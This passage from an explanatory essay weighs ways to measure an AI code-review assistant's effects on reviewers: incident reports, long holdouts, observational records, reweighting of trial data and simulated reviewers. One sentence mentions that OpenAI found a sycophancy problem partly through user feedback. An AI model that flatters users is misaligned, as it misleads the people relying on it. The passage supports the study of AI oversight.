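**Incident and user reports.** Reports can reveal a problem that nobody thought to measure. User feedback was among the signals OpenAI was watching when it discovered the sycophancy problem. But people can only report what they notice, so a reviewer who misses a defect won't report it. Reports also lack a comparison group. If reviewers use the assistant on 80% of diffs and it makes no difference, we would still expect eight out of ten incidents to come from diffs reviewed with it. The company can find some of the missed defects before they cause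 trouble by having engineers thoroughly re-examine a random sample of approved diffs, but the sample would be too small to find the rarest ones.

A long holdout keeps the comparison random, so it is the best evidence on slow effects. It is no better than a short trial at detecting harm that its metrics don't cover, and a small holdout group contains few rare failures. The results also come late, because most reviewers will have been using the assistant for a year by the time a year-long holdout reveals a loss of skill.

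Observational records of everyday work cover far more cases than any trial, including unusual ones, but they can mix the effect of the AI with the effects of other changes that happen at the same time. In the colonoscopy study, the number of patients nearly doubled just as the AI arrived, and collecting more records of the same kind would not have separated the two effects.

People also find new uses for AI after a trial ends. In an example from Chou and colleagues, a two-week experiment on a coding agent covers mostly routine debugging, but users later start to rely on the agent to move code between systems. If the trial included a few such migrations, analysts can give them more weight to match the new pattern of use. If it included none, reweighting can't supply the missing result, and the company needs either a new trial or close monitoring of the migrations.

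A newer option is to simulate people. A company could ask a language model to act as a reviewer and show it a million diffs, with dangerous defects as rare as they are in reality. Chou and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether such evidence can ever replace a live experiment. The argument for using it is strongest when real data are scarce or risky to collect, but that is also when a wrong answer can do the most damage. Before using simulated reviewers to study oversight, the company would have to compare them with real reviewers to show that both overlook rare defects equally often.
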